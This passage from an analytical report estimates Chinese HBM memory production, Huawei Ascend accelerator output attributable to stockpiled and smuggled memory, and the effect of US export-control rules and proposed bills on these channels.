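장 reports that the investment bank Nomura also estimates a 25% yield for HBM3E after final testing. This would be consistent with Morgan Stanley's 40% if Morgan Stanley's figure refers to dies, Nomura's refers to finished stacks, and about five in eight stacks survive assembly. Yield also depends on the standard, since a stack too slow to pass as HBM3E might still pass as HBM3.

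Low yields are normal when production starts. Chinese media say that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E, though neither company publishes its yields. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. At the top of that range, CXMT would match SK Hynix's yield within about half a year of starting production, which seems optimistic.

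The number of stacks depends on the number of wafers as well as the yield. A standard wafer holds about 520 dies of 121 square millimetres, roughly the footprint of an HBM3 stack. That is enough for 65 eight-high stacks if none failed, or about 16 at a yield of 25%. The table applies this calculation to the wafer estimates of Wang and colleagues, which Epoch AI also uses.

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM, per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Good stacks per month at 25% | At 40% | At 70% |
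|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 80,000 | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 490,000 | 780,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 890,000 | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.6 million | 2.6 million | 4.6 million |

These are year-end rates, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts rose steadily between the year-end figures, the total for that period is about 110,000 wafers, enough for 1.8 million stacks at a 25% yield. The same calculation for 2027 gives about 385,000 wafers, enough for 6.3 million stacks at a 25% yield or 10 million at 40%.

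CXMT's accounts support the low starting point. Its 2025 revenue was about $8.6 billion, roughly 99% of it from ordinary memory. Even if the remaining 1% came entirely from HBM, CXMT would have sold only about 360,000 stacks at $240 each.

### Where the memory is lost

An HBM stack can fail at any of several manufacturing steps, and export controls affect some steps more than others. Epoch AI lists the tools for each step in an appendix on Huawei's plans to stack logic dies, which requires much of the same equipment as making HBM.

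| Step | What goes wrong | Access to foreign tools |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through the silicon | Thousands of deep, narrow holes must all be the right shape | US controls cover Lam Research's tools but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the holes with copper | A gap in the copper breaks the connection | Controlled |
| Thinning and cutting the wafer | Thin silicon cracks and chips easily | Few restrictions |
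| Stacking and bonding the dies | Heat warps the dies, and joints fail | Some newer bonding machines are controlled |
| Inspection | One missed defect can ruin a whole stack | Not controlled |

The controls on stacking equipment have probably slowed CXMT less than they appear to. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could no longer buy the Korean company Hanmi's bonding machines for HBM3, but that older machines would do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT had also stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024, and it could still buy equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the stack's vertical connections.

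In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses more of its output before die stacking begins than afterwards, although they call stacking the company's main obstacle. About 65% of the dies fail on the wafer, compared with 30% of the stacks later. The DRAM dies in HBM are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements, so more of them fail.

Stacking becomes a bigger problem as the stacks grow taller. If 70% of eight-high stacks survive and each layer carries the same risk, about 95.6% of layers go on successfully. Twelve layers would then give:

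*0.956¹² ≈ 58%*

Moving from eight-high to twelve-high stacks would lower the overall yield from 25% to about 20%, and each stack would use 50% more dies. That may be why Epoch AI expects Huawei to build the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT first, since it can use eight-high stacks. The 144-gigabyte version probably needs twelve-high stacks.

The packaging houses JCET and Tongfu are developing the steps that turn CXMT's wafers into stacks, which the Korean makers and Micron do in-house. CXMT is also building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for 17.1 billion yuan, but 장 reports that its opening has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. If stacking capacity is short, some of the wafers in the estimates above will have waited to be stacked.

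### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron. Patel and colleagues calculated that less than half of CXMT's capacity could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year, but CXMT would first have to buy and install the extra tools HBM requires.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM production. The worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's share-sale prospectus earmarks 29.5 billion yuan for production lines and research but doesn't mention HBM.

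The forecasts of rapid growth therefore depend on political pressure as much as on engineering. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the government will push CXMT to give HBM more wafers. That assumption is reasonable, because Chinese state investors own more than 30% of the company and China's AI chipmakers badly need the memory, but the figure of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 is still much less certain than the one for 2025.

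Chinese HBM won't necessarily replace smuggled stacks one for one, either. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory, and Wang and colleagues believe Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it.

### XMC and Huawei's own brand

XMC, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, is also starting to make HBM, but little is known about how much. Epoch AI assumes it produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Two other companies, JHICC and Swaysure, may add meaningful capacity by 2030.

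Huawei hasn't said who makes the DRAM dies for its own brands, HiBL and HiZQ, so they aren't evidence of a further source. HiZQ could still differ in design. Wang and colleagues write that Huawei and CXMT will have custom HBM that departs from the published standard, which would help them make up for slower memory. Delivering 1 terabyte per second over the standard 1,024 wires requires each wire to carry about 7.8 billion bits per second. With 2,048 wires, each would need to carry only 3.9 billion, slightly more than in fast HBM2E. But a processor built only for the wider connection couldn't use standard Korean stacks, the kind Huawei has reportedly asked customers to find for the 960DT.

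### Building an accelerator without HBM

Huawei's other response to the shortage is the 950PR, which probably uses memory closer to the LPDDR in phones than to HBM. When the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026, CXMT was already making LPDDR in large volumes, but its HBM output was far too small to supply hundreds of thousands of chips. Wafers are also scarce, and each one yields more than three times as many bits of LPDDR as of HBM, so the wafers needed to give one accelerator its HBM could supply LPDDR for at least three accelerators with the same memory capacity.

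Huawei gives up bandwidth with the 950PR, which reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory. The 950DT, which has the same logic die, reads 4 terabytes per second.

For reading prompts, this often makes no difference. Epoch AI gives the logic die's speed as 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. If the model has one byte per weight and uses every weight for every token, the chip performs two operations per byte for each token it processes together. Computing takes longer than reading the weights once the number of tokens exceeds:

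*operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)*

This threshold is about 310 tokens for the 950PR and 125 for the 950DT. With a prompt of several thousand tokens, computing speed limits both chips, and the 950DT's faster memory makes almost no difference. The threshold is higher for mixture-of-experts models, in which different tokens need different weights, but an operator can reach it by processing several prompts together.

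Generating each token with Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE requires reading 39 gigabytes from memory, which would take a 950PR about 24 milliseconds and a 950DT about 10. In this simplified case with one user, the 950PR could produce at most 41 tokens per second and the 950DT 103.

Huawei therefore intends the chips to work together. The 950PR processes the prompt and passes the resulting key-value cache to a 950DT, which generates the answer. An operator with many 950PRs and few 950DTs could process long documents quickly but would generate answers slowly. That mix suits tasks with long inputs and short outputs. It works less well for models that reason at length before answering, or for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text to learn from.

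Patel and colleagues went further in September 2025, writing that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning and for serving models at large scale. That is too broad, because chips with slower memory can read prompts, which is a substantial part of serving a model. But they were right that such chips can't replace HBM for the rest of the work. Huawei seems to agree, since its published plans through 2029 show no other chip with memory this slow.

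### Did the 2025 forecast hold up?

Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The table compares their forecasts with later estimates.

| | Forecast of September 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM stacks in 2026 | About 2 million | About 1.5 million, inferred from Epoch AI |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | About 240,000 950DTs, by Epoch AI's estimate |
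| CXMT's HBM3E | Likely in 2026 | Mass production from November |
| CXMT's total DRAM wafers | 257,000 a month in 2026 | About 350,000 a month by the end of 2026 |

The two estimates of Ascend output are close, but largely by coincidence. Patel and colleagues divided 2 million stacks by the eight in each 910C to get 250,000 chips, which leaves no stacks for rival designers or packaging losses. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips based on the 950DT, which uses four stacks. If 80% of packages work, those chips would need 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which implies total Chinese production of about 1.5 million stacks.

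Even 1.5 million may be too high. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026, so with a five-month lag, CXMT had to start the wafers for that year's chips by July. No one had reported even small quantities of HBM3E by then, and ordinary HBM3 is too slow for the chip's published bandwidth. To reach Epoch AI's figure, CXMT and XMC would have had to make custom or unusually fast HBM in volume by the summer, and no public report describes that.

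The forecast was furthest off on Huawei's total output. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign memory, but Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many, about half of them 950PRs. Huawei announced the 950PR later in the month the forecast came out.

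## How many Ascend chips do the intermediary channels supply?

By Epoch AI's figures, memory smuggled after the ban went into about 230,000 of the 2.3 million Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025 and 2026. A range of 45,000 to 115,000 is easier to defend, because some of the memory was probably counted twice and some stacks were broken during removal. The stockpile supplied memory for far more chips, but it probably won't outlast 2026. Huawei couldn't lawfully buy any of this memory itself, so in a broad sense intermediaries supplied all of it.

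### What makes up the estimate of 1.5 million?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get and which chip could use it.

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A 950-series chip performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for that chip. The 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.81 of an H100.

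| Memory source and chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of units | Share of H100-equivalents | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM, 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Stockpile, 910C | 280,000 | 226,000 | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Smuggled in 2025, 910C | 150,000 | 121,000 | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Chinese HBM, 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% |
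| Smuggled in 2026, 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The total is about 888,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000. Foreign memory accounts for a third of the units but 44% of the computing power, because the older 910C is the stronger chip on this measure. Memory smuggled since the ban accounts for 15% of the units and 18% of the computing power. Without foreign memory, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, so foreign memory raises its computing output by more than three-quarters.

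The 750,000 figure is less certain than some of the others because it is a sales plan. RTHK (2026) reported it in March, citing two insiders, and said that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. If nearly all the chips ship in those six months, Huawei has to deliver about 125,000 a month. A shortfall would not change the number of chips with smuggled memory, but it would raise their share. If Huawei ships 500,000 950PRs instead of 750,000, for example, chips with smuggled memory would make up 18% of all units.

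The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI uses year-end wafer rates and a five-month manufacturing lag, which together cut the 2026 figure by three quarters. Even 240,000 may be too high, since CXMT began mass-producing HBM3E only in November.

### How much of the stockpile was left for 2026?

Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% of them reached Huawei:

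*13,000,000 × 0.8 = 10,400,000 stacks*

It then subtracts the memory Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, when it made roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

*300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6,080,000 stacks in working chips*

Only 80% of packages work, so Huawei had to use more memory than this:

*6,080,000 ÷ 0.8 = 7,600,000 stacks*

That leaves 2.8 million stacks. At eight per package, they fill 350,000 packages, of which 80% work:

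*2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 working 910Cs*

The result is sensitive to small changes because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks were enough for 1.04 million working 910Cs, but the chips it had already built had used enough stacks for 760,000 of those. Each percentage point of packaging yield adds or removes 13,000 chips. The table shows how many 910Cs the remaining stacks could supply under other assumptions, rounded to the nearest 5,000.

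| Share of the 13 million stacks reaching Huawei | 80% packaging yield | 75% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 540,000 | 460,000 | 380,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 215,000 | 150,000 |
| 70% | 150,000 | 95,000 | 35,000 |

The starting date also matters, because Chinese firms had been buying Samsung memory since early 2024, and the chips Huawei built that spring and summer may also have used some of the 13 million stacks. At an 80% yield, the Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 would have needed at least 9.8 million of the 10.4 million stacks, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. At a 75% yield, they would have needed slightly more than 10.4 million. That fits Patel and colleagues' prediction that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

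Board prices suggest that the stockpile lasted longer. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and only around 22% more by September, which was still far too little to cover the cost of grey-market memory. Huawei either still had old memory stacks or was selling boards it had finished earlier.

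### How does smuggling in 2025 add 150,000 chips?

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei put the memory smuggled in 2025 into 910Cs that same year. About 150,000 of the 610,000 chips made by the end of 2025 therefore contained smuggled memory, and Huawei could keep the stockpiled memory it would otherwise have used. This raises the number of 910Cs it can make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

All 430,000 Ascend chips would contain memory from before the ban, even though smuggling made 150,000 of them possible. A teardown of a 2026 chip would reveal only old Samsung HBM2E.

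Each of the 80,000 950DTs contains four 24-gigabyte stacks of memory smuggled in 2026. At an 80% packaging yield, making them would require 400,000 usable stacks.

### How well does the smuggling estimate hold up?

Epoch AI derived both figures from CoAsia's and Faraday's excess revenue, at $15 per gigabyte of memory, and assumed that Huawei received 80% of the total. The calculation amounts to this:

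*chips = excess revenue × Huawei's share × share of stacks recovered × packaging yield ÷ (price per gigabyte × gigabytes per chip)*

If every stack survived removal, the estimate of 150,000 910Cs would imply about $450 million of excess revenue in 2025, and the estimate of 80,000 950DTs would imply about $180 million in 2026.

The 2025 figure looks too high because it may count the same memory twice. Faraday's excess was between $190 million and $230 million, depending on the baseline, so CoAsia's would have to be the remaining $220 million to $260 million. The two amounts are nearly equal, as one would expect if CoAsia sold the memory to Faraday. CoAsia could instead have sold a similar amount to other customers, but counting only Faraday's excess is safer. Even that overstates the memory, because Faraday's revenue also covered processors and packaging.

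A lower memory price could move the 2025 result the other way. Grunewald and Akula valued Samsung's stacks at a little over $140 each, or about $9 per gigabyte for a 16-gigabyte stack. At that price, the same revenue would represent two-thirds more memory.

For 2026, $15 is probably too low. A 20% rise in HBM3E contract prices would bring it to $18, and a seller who knew the memory was going to China could charge much more. Stan relays a Shenzhen broker's quote of $4,000 for one unit, which comes to $167 per gigabyte for a 24-gigabyte stack. That price, charged inside China, includes the smugglers' cut, so the distributor would normally receive far less.

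Epoch AI's account of the method includes no deduction for stacks that workshops ruin during removal. Nobody has published a recovery rate, so the table uses the same illustrative rates as the earlier calculation of smugglers' income. It shows working chips in thousands, 910Cs for 2025 and 96-gigabyte 950DTs for 2026. Huawei's share and the packaging yield stay at 80%.

| Year and excess revenue | Price per gigabyte | All stacks recovered | 80% | 50% | 20% |
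|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: $450 million, both firms | $9 | 250 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| 2025: $450 million, both firms | $15 | 150 | 120 | 75 | 30 |
| 2025: $230 million, Faraday only | $15 | 77 | 61 | 38 | 15 |
| 2025: $190 million, Faraday only | $15 | 63 | 51 | 32 | 13 |
| 2026: $180 million | $15 | 80 | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| 2026: $180 million | $18 | 67 | 53 | 33 | 13 |
| 2026: $180 million | $45 | 27 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
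| 2026: $180 million | $167 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The full range is 14,000 to 330,000 chips over the two years, but either extreme would require every assumption to be off in the same direction. The range narrows to about 45,000 to 115,000 chips if we count only Faraday's excess in 2025, take a price of $18 to $45 in 2026, and assume that workshops recover 50% to 80% of the stacks.

The true number could fall outside this range. If Faraday's extra sales were lawful chips that stayed intact, and CoAsia's 2026 growth came from higher prices for ordinary memory, the method has measured no smuggling. But it also can't detect memory that moved through other companies, such as the smuggler's design firm that The Information described.

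A small operation that recovered 5,000 HBM stacks a year would supply about 1% of the 400,000 that Epoch AI's figure for 2026 requires. Eighty such operations, or a few much larger ones, could supply the full amount.

### Would the smuggled memory fit the chips?

For 2025, Epoch AI assumes HBM3 or HBM3E, but the HBM2E that SemiAnalysis reported suits the 910C better. If the smuggled memory was HBM2E, the figure of 150,000 chips could still be right, and HBM2E's lower price would support a higher one.

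If the memory assigned to Huawei in 2025 was HBM3E, Huawei probably had to save it for the 950DT. The 24 million gigabytes would be enough for 200,000 working 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Huawei's output in 2026 would then include 520,000 950DTs instead of 320,000, and 280,000 910Cs instead of 430,000. Total computing power would fall slightly, because the extra 950DTs would add 101,000 H100-equivalents and the lost 910Cs would remove 121,000.

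Ordinary HBM3 would be the worst purchase, because the 910C probably can't use it and its standard speed is too slow for the 950DT.

The assumption is better supported for 2026, because the Shenzhen broker quoted a price for HBM3E. If the smuggled memory was HBM2E, the same number of gigabytes would be enough for 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

### Does Huawei get 80% of it?

Epoch AI chose 80% because that is roughly Huawei's share of China's domestic production of AI computing power. But much of Huawei's output in 2026 comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and from 910Cs built with stockpiled memory. Huawei's rivals may depend more on newly smuggled HBM stacks.

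Cambricon is the clearest example. Guohai Securities, a Chinese brokerage quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, wrote in August that Cambricon's 690 had entered mass production in early 2026 with 196 gigabytes of HBM3. CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably that June, so most of the memory in the first 690s was probably foreign. Cambricon could have bought some of it before the ban.

At an 80% packaging yield, 50,000 Cambricon 690s would need about 12 million gigabytes of memory. In Epoch AI's scenario for 2026, smugglers bring in that much for all Chinese designers. If Cambricon made 50,000 690s with smuggled memory, either smugglers brought in more than the scenario assumes or Huawei received much less of it. If Huawei received 50% of the smuggled memory, its 950DT output would fall from 80,000 to 50,000.

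### Can Huawei afford stacks at $4,000?

Four stacks at the broker's price cost $16,000. A fifth of packages fail and normally take their memory with them, so each working 950DT would use $20,000 worth of stacks:

*$16,000 ÷ 0.8 = $20,000*

Without an authoritative price, Epoch AI assumed the whole chip would sell for $20,000. If the memory alone cost that much, Huawei would have nothing left from the sale to pay for the logic dies, the packaging or the rest of the card.

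Chinese buyers reportedly face a much higher price. Reuters reported a price of $37,255 for a 950DT card in September, which leaves about $17,000 after the cost of the memory. Two months earlier, the quoted price was equivalent to $25,000 to $31,000, which would have left $5,000 to $11,000.

Using smuggled memory therefore makes commercial sense for the 950DT, but only because card prices have risen so much. It does not make sense for the 910C, whose eight stacks would cost about twice as much as the finished board. This supports Epoch AI's decision to assign the memory smuggled in 2026 to the 950DT.

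Filling 80,000 950DTs this way would cost about $1.6 billion. That would be a large expense even for Huawei, which expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### How do other estimates compare?

The published totals for 2025 agree fairly well, but those for 2026 differ by a factor of five. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports one of the lower figures for 2025, a forecast by Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (September 2025) gives another set of figures, from people who described Huawei's plans.

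| Source | Year | Ascends | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 653,000 were 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | |
| Wall Street Journal, relayed by TrendForce | 2025 | More than 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Mizuho, relayed by TechNode | 2025 | 700,000 | All versions of the 910 |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | Up to 1 million dies for all Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | About 300,000 | Assumes no more foreign HBM |
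| Bloomberg | 2026 | About 700,000 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a successor |
| Wall Street Journal, relayed by Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei's expectation |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Median estimate |

The agreement between Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal supports the total but is little evidence about the memory, because Huawei could reach 1.5 million chips with more 950PRs and no smuggled HBM. Epoch AI also takes both the size of the stockpile and CXMT's wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so the two sources are not independent.

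Bloomberg's sources disagree with the others mainly about the 910C in 2025, counting 300,000, about half as many as Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis. A 910C uses two dies, so 300,000 would take 600,000 of Huawei's 1 million dies. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, which use one die each, Huawei made about 700,000 Ascends that year, the number Mizuho forecast.

Over two years, the two totals nearly match. Bloomberg's figures add up to 900,000 910Cs, with 300,000 in 2025 and 600,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's stockpile calculation, which excludes smuggling, comes to 890,000, with 610,000 in 2025 and 280,000 in 2026. If Huawei made fewer 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch AI calculated, more of the stockpile was left for 2026, and Huawei could have met the plan Bloomberg described without smuggled memory. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics also expected Huawei to keep relying on its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026.

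The same sources said Huawei was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs to customers in 2025 and would keep about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The figure of 200,000 Ascends that circulated that year, which Patel and colleagues dismissed as far too low, may have covered only sales to outside customers.

Epoch AI's forecast of 320,000 units for the 950DT may be too high. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was aiming for 100,000 units of a successor chip due in late 2026, apparently the 950DT. Huawei may have raised its target since, but a chip that goes on sale in the last quarter has little time to reach 320,000 units. Any 950DTs Huawei can't finish by December will count towards 2027, along with the smuggled memory inside them.

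Huawei's expected revenue suggests the same. At early-2026 prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in 84 billion yuan, or $12.5 billion. That exceeds the $12 billion Huawei reportedly expected, even without any 950DT sales. The $12 billion could still include some 950DTs if Huawei sold chips at a discount or kept some for its own cloud.

### What will smuggled memory be worth in 2027?

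Without a stockpile, Huawei will have only Chinese and newly smuggled HBM for its most powerful chips. It has also brought forward the 960DT, which needs a great deal of memory. David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the chip would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that this is three quarters earlier than planned and that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

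A 960DT carries 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as a 950DT. The smuggled memory that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei in 2026 would therefore fill only about 27,000 working 960DTs, instead of 80,000 950DTs. Huawei plans to double performance with this generation, which would make each 960DT worth about one H100. The same memory would then provide about 27,000 H100-equivalents, a third fewer than if Huawei used it in 950DTs.

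Huawei might accept that loss because customers who train large models need fewer, faster chips with more memory each, and it can charge more for those chips. But if Huawei wants the most computing power from each smuggled stack, it would do better to use the stacks in the 950DT.

### How much would smuggling close the gap with Nvidia?

Any plausible volume of smuggled memory makes very little difference to Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of that, and only 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Without the memory smuggled in 2025 and 2026, the figure would be about 3.2%.

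Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips would have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total for the year.

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an extreme case where Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, it would produce about 11 million, or 11%.

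The reason it stays so low is that memory is only part of the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

*11 × 9 ≈ 100*

If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much as before, roughly the same amount as Nvidia. Nvidia would still have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so Huawei would have about 11% of Nvidia's total computing power.

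No smuggling network could move that much memory. At $15 per gigabyte, it would cost more than $40 billion, over twice what the world spent on HBM in 2024. Smuggling an amount equal to China's domestic supply would cost about $4 billion and raise Huawei's share from 1% to 2%. The scenario is therefore most useful as an upper limit. It shows that HBM smuggling can't make Huawei a rival to Nvidia in total output this decade, if Epoch AI is right about how far ahead Nvidia's chips will be.

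### Why the extra chips still matter in China

China's own supply of computing power is a better measure than Nvidia's worldwide output of what smuggled memory is worth to a Chinese company, which can't buy most of Nvidia's chips. In separate research on smuggled accelerators, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That was about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million.

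The 230,000 Ascends that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory amount to about 162,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of that total. The narrower range of 45,000 to 115,000 chips amounts to 2% to 4%. Smuggled accelerators have added much more, an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

A few per cent of a country's computing power can still be a lot for one company. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The 150,000 910Cs attributed to smuggling in 2025 would be enough for nine clusters of 16,000. The 80,000 950DTs would nearly fill ten of Huawei's new SuperPoDs, which link 8,192 chips each.

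Chinese buyers are acting as though even small numbers of chips matter. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips, and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had set aside for its own use, one of Reuters' sources said. ByteDance already buys from Huawei and Cambricon. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was deliberately running its R1 model slowly for users to save computing power. Another 10,000 accelerators would let a company in that position answer users faster or serve more customers, however many Nvidia sells elsewhere.

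H100-equivalents also understate what HBM adds, because they don't account for memory bandwidth. A 950DT has half the computing speed of an H100 but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates text. Measured by bandwidth, the chips attributed to smuggled memory equal about 240,000 H100s. Tech Buzz China likewise considers Huawei more competitive in text generation than in training.

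Huawei's weaker software reduces that advantage. Epoch AI considers its programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's, so customers get less out of each chip than its specifications suggest. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Until the software improves, the extra chips will help Chinese companies more with running their models than with training new ones.

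## What has been done to close these channels, and what would work?

Governments have done little about HBM diversion specifically. The closest response is a US rule of November 2026, which makes it harder for some chip designers to use foreign packaging houses but mainly targets Chinese companies that rent accelerators abroad. Checks at the first sale would probably do more against smuggling, because only three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. Controls on Chinese memory makers don't address smuggling, and if they work, they will make smuggled memory more valuable.

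### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round US controls by using American chips remotely in third-country data centres. Morrison Foerster point out that the new control on those data centres expressly excludes HBM.

The rule also affects packaging. Until November, a packaging house on the US-approved list could clear a modest chip made at 16/14 nanometres or finer by attesting to its transistor count. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a report in the Korean electronics newspaper ETNews, this no longer works if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if the designer is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Foundries have lost the equivalent option. The chips now need a licence unless the US has approved or authorised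 the designer.

The change closes the main opening that the January 2025 foundry rule left for Chinese designers, including honest ones. A Shanghai company with an ordinary networking chip now faces the same obstacle as a shell company. Packaging houses, including the six Korean firms among the 24 on the approved list, will lose some lawful work.

The rule only partly blocks decoy packages. It would obstruct a design firm in Hong Kong or Singapore but not necessarily one in Taiwan or South Korea, and nobody has published where the smuggler's firm is based. It also doesn't cover processors made on older processes. In the alleged Taiwanese chain, the rule's effect would have depended on whether officials treated Faraday or its Chinese clients as the designer.

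The bureau moved quickly this time. It filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, whereas it had given HBM exporters 29 days' notice in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula had urged it to give as little warning as possible.

### Bills and investigations

In June 2026, two senators from different parties asked the Trump administration to stop contract chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The November rule partly does this, because it takes into account who the designer's ultimate parent is. A House member similarly called on the government to enforce the existing rule on chipmakers' customer checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

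Pressure on Congress grew in November after reports about Nvidia's contacts with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia accelerators to China. Financial News' *對中 강경파로 주도권 넘어간 美의회* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, says Congress was trying to add the first three bills in this table to the annual defence bill. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the fourth in April 2025.

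| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on HBM diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China before the government licenses them | None on decoy packages, which ship without a licence |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking and remote disabling in exported AI chips | Little; decoy processors are too weak to count as advanced AI chips |
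| MATCH Act | Press allies, including South Korea, to match US controls on chipmaking equipment for China | None on smuggling, but it could slow Chinese HBM production |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who expose export violations | Could expose any of the routes |

Investigators have focused more on AI servers than on memory. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes US investigations of executives and employees of the server maker Supermicro, who allegedly diverted restricted servers to China. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have detained people in a connected case involving the Taiwanese company Albatron. Nvidia reportedly tightened its own checks in response, which suggests that a few investigations can change how a supplier treats its customers.

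Public discussion in South Korea has been about what Washington might do next. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) reports that, as a result of the Nvidia affair, Samsung and SK Hynix might have to verify end users, intended uses and re-exports more thoroughly, which would add expense and delays. It does not report that anyone had ordered such checks.

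### Could the rules count the memory in a package?

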